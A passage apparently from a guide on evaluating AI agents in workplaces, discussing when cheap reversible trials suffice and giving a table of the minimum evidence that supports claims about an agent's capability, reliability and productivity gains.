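An employee who wants an agent to turn meeting notes into a list of actions can simply try it. They were at the meeting, so they can check the list in a minute, and they can delete it if it's wrong. A $20 monthly subscription pays for itself if it saves half an hour of work a month at $40 an hour and the employee uses that time for something the company needs. Even a small trial would cost more than several years of the subscription.

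The same applies to piecework that is easy to judge on delivery, such as the logo in the earlier example, because the company can hire the freelancer again next time.

Low cost alone isn't enough, because a cheap agent that sends customers subtly wrong advice isn't easy to check or reverse. Being able to cancel a contract quickly protects a company only if it can tell when to cancel. In the support example, the company would struggle to distinguish a 2% gain from a 10% gain using monthly totals, because the number and difficulty of cases also change.

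Some decisions don't depend on productivity. If the law requires a person to approve every case, or the agent has failed nearly every past task in a fair test, a pilot of unsupervised work would waste money.

### Matching evidence to claims

Each row of the table gives the minimum evidence that would reasonably support a claim about an agent in one organisation. Stronger evidence is better where mistakes would have serious consequences.

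| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The agent can do this kind of task | A test on a random sample of the organisation's past tasks, graded to the standard for staff |
| It follows the rules when a case changes midway | Simulated systems and users, with a separate log of every action |
| Staff work faster with the new model than with the old one | A trial that randomly assigns people to the two models on typical tasks |
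| Staff do this task faster with AI than without | A trial that randomly assigns people or tasks to work with and without it |
| It meets a reliability target with a given amount of checking | Held-out cases, with the review rule fixed beforehand and evidence of how many errors the reviewers catch |
| It makes a serious error in fewer than one case in 1,000 | About 3,000 representative cases without one |
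| Teams finish more work | A randomised pilot or a staggered rollout with comparable groups, measured at the last stage of the work |
| The organisation is better off | The same comparison, with the money gained and every cost of the agent included |
| Employees find it useful | A survey that includes people who stopped using it |
| Other organisations would gain as much | Studies in several workplaces that differ in the conditions likely to matter |
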